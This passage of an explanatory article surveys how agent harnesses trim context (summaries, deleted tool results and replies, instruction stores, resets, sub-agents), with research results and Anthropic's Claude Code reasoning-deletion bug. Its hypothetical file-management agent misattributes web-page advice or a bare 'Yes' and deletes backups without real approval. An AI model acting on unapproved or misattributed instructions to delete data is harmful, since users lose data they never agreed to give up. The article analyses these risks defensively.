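| Summary at a set length | 59.3% | 60.4% |
| All tool results deleted except the last | 60.3% | 59.5% |
| Only the latest tool results kept | 60.1% | 59.9% |
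| Latest tool results kept, with summaries | 62.9% | 60.2% |
| Sub-agents with clean contexts | 64.9% | 57.5% |

Some of the improvement came from extra searching. On the benchmark BrowseComp, Qwen3.5 made about 22 tool calls per question with its full history and 40 to 58 with the other methods. Xia and colleagues see shorter contexts mainly as a way to keep the model exploring. The results don't show whether the model attributed messages more accurately.

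Clearing tool results creates a subtler problem with sources. Suppose the agent reads the web page about old backups and writes, "Backups more than a year old can go." If the harness later deletes the page from the context, the note remains under the assistant tag with no record of where the advice came from.

### Removing the assistant's replies

A harness could instead delete what the model wrote. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this on real conversations with four models, from Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.2. They kept the user's messages and either replaced each earlier reply with a placeholder or reduced it to one sentence. They also tried keeping only the last exchange, or only the current message. They used GPT-5 to compare the resulting answers with answers based on the full history.

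One-sentence summaries often matched or beat the full history. Keeping only the last exchange was also often good enough, and both methods used roughly an eighth of the context. Quality fell modestly with placeholders and substantially when everything was deleted. The models needed so little history partly because 36.4% of the user's later messages were self-contained.

A model's old replies sometimes made its new ones worse, which Huang and colleagues call context pollution. In one conversation, the user asked for code that plotted data with one method, and later asked for a different method. With its earlier code in the context, the model copied a setting that didn't suit the new method and introduced a bug. It wrote a correct version when the earlier code was left out.

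Removing replies would also remove notes such as "approved, go ahead", which the file-management agent might mistake for the user's words. But it can make the user's real words ambiguous. If the agent asks, "May I delete the temporary folder?" and the user answers "Yes", deleting the question removes the record of what the user approved. The agent could then take the "Yes" as permission to delete the backups. Huang and colleagues studied chats rather than agents that need permission, so their results don't show how often this would happen.

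### Storing instructions apart from the conversation

*Rhea* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that handles user messages and assistant replies differently. The system searches each user message for lasting instructions, first with keyword rules and then, if necessary, with a small language model. It stores these instructions word for word and puts them at the start of every new context. It compresses the assistant's replies into short sequences of vectors, and restores the full text of an exchange only if it closely matches the current question.

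With Mistral-7B-Instruct, Rhea raised average quality, as scored by GPT-4, by 1.04 points on a 10-point scale, a 16% improvement over strong alternatives. The longest test averaged more than 60 turns. The comparison covers the whole system, so separate storage accounts for only part of the improvement.

Wang and colleagues built a simpler store that works alongside ordinary compaction. A 9-billion-parameter model reads only the user's messages, copies out any constraints, and adds them after the summary. The model captured 90–95% of the constraints. On questions with two possible answers, compliance rose from about 54%, little better than guessing, to 93–96%.

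Both systems take instructions only from user messages, so a command in a web page can't enter the store directly. This protection depends on messages being labelled correctly. If a harness inserts "Proceed" as a user message, the store may record it as an instruction too.

Instructions also have to expire. Rhea updates its store M after each user message u as follows:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ ∪ IR(uₜ)

IR picks out the lasting instructions in a message. The formula adds these to the store but never removes any, so if the user says "Do not delete anything until I approve" and later approves one deletion, the original rule remains. That is safe but could leave the agent stuck. It is more dangerous if the user first says "delete whatever you like" and then changes their mind, because the old permission could still apply. Storing each instruction with its date and any later message that changed it would help.

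### Starting again

A context reset goes further than compaction by starting a new session with only selected material. The agent or the user can write a handover note containing the goal, the current state and the remaining work. This note is still a summary, but the user can read and correct it before the new session begins. If the user then sends the rule again, it appears under the user tag again, in the user's own words.

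A reset also removes earlier mistakes that the model might build on. In Laban and Hayashi's experiments, models did far better when they received all the requirements in one message than when they had already attempted answers along the way. But the agent's notes can carry the same mistakes into the new context. A useful note for the file-management agent would quote the user's prohibition, list the approvals the user has actually given, and label the agent's guesses as such.

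Delegating to a sub-agent is a smaller kind of reset, in which the sub-agent starts with a clean context and returns only a summary of its result. In Xia and colleagues' tests, this was the best way of shortening the context for Qwen3.5 and the worst for GLM-4.7, so its success seems to depend on how well the model delegates. The sub-agent also receives the main agent's instructions under the user tag and can't check them against the human's original words, which makes a claim such as "the user has approved this" harder to question.

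### When trimming goes wrong

Deleting the wrong text can look much like a model getting worse as a conversation grows longer. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) describes a change the company made on 26 March to save money when users returned to old sessions. If a session had been idle for more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once. Because of a bug, it deleted the reasoning again on every later turn.

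Each request now kept only the latest block of reasoning. If the user sent a message while the agent was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current task disappeared. The agent still had the record of its actions but increasingly lost its reasons for them. The bug affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 until Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

Two other changes also lowered quality around the same time, so the bug doesn't account for every complaint. But it does show that earlier reasoning can't always be discarded safely. In Salle and colleagues' tests, removing older reasoning before compaction lowered GPT-5.4's score on replicating research papers from 0.59 to 0.43, though it didn't hurt Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.3-Codex. Mittal's agents also did worse with a shortened history that left out their earlier reasoning.

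### What each remedy restores and risks

| Remedy | What it can restore | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating an instruction | The rule's influence on the next few replies | A copy under the wrong role, or a rule the user has since changed |
| Summarising | Space, and a clearer view of the task | Missing prohibitions and statements without sources |
| Restarting with a handover | A short context that the user can check | Anything the note omits or gets wrong |
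| Using sub-agents | A clean context for each part of the task | The main agent's words under the user's tag |
| Deleting old tool results | Space, with the user's messages intact | Conclusions whose evidence has gone |

A reminder is better when the rule is still in the context but the model has stopped following it, while a reset is better when the context is full of failed attempts or wrong assumptions. If a summary has removed the information about where a statement came from, neither can recover it unless the harness has kept the original messages elsewhere.

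A cautious harness for the file-management agent would therefore delete old folder listings first, since the agent can list the folders again. If that didn't free enough space, it would summarise the agent's own work but keep every user message word for word, along with any question the user was answering. User messages usually take up little room in an agent's run. In the tool-use contexts that Wang and colleagues compiled, about 9 of every 120 messages came from the user.
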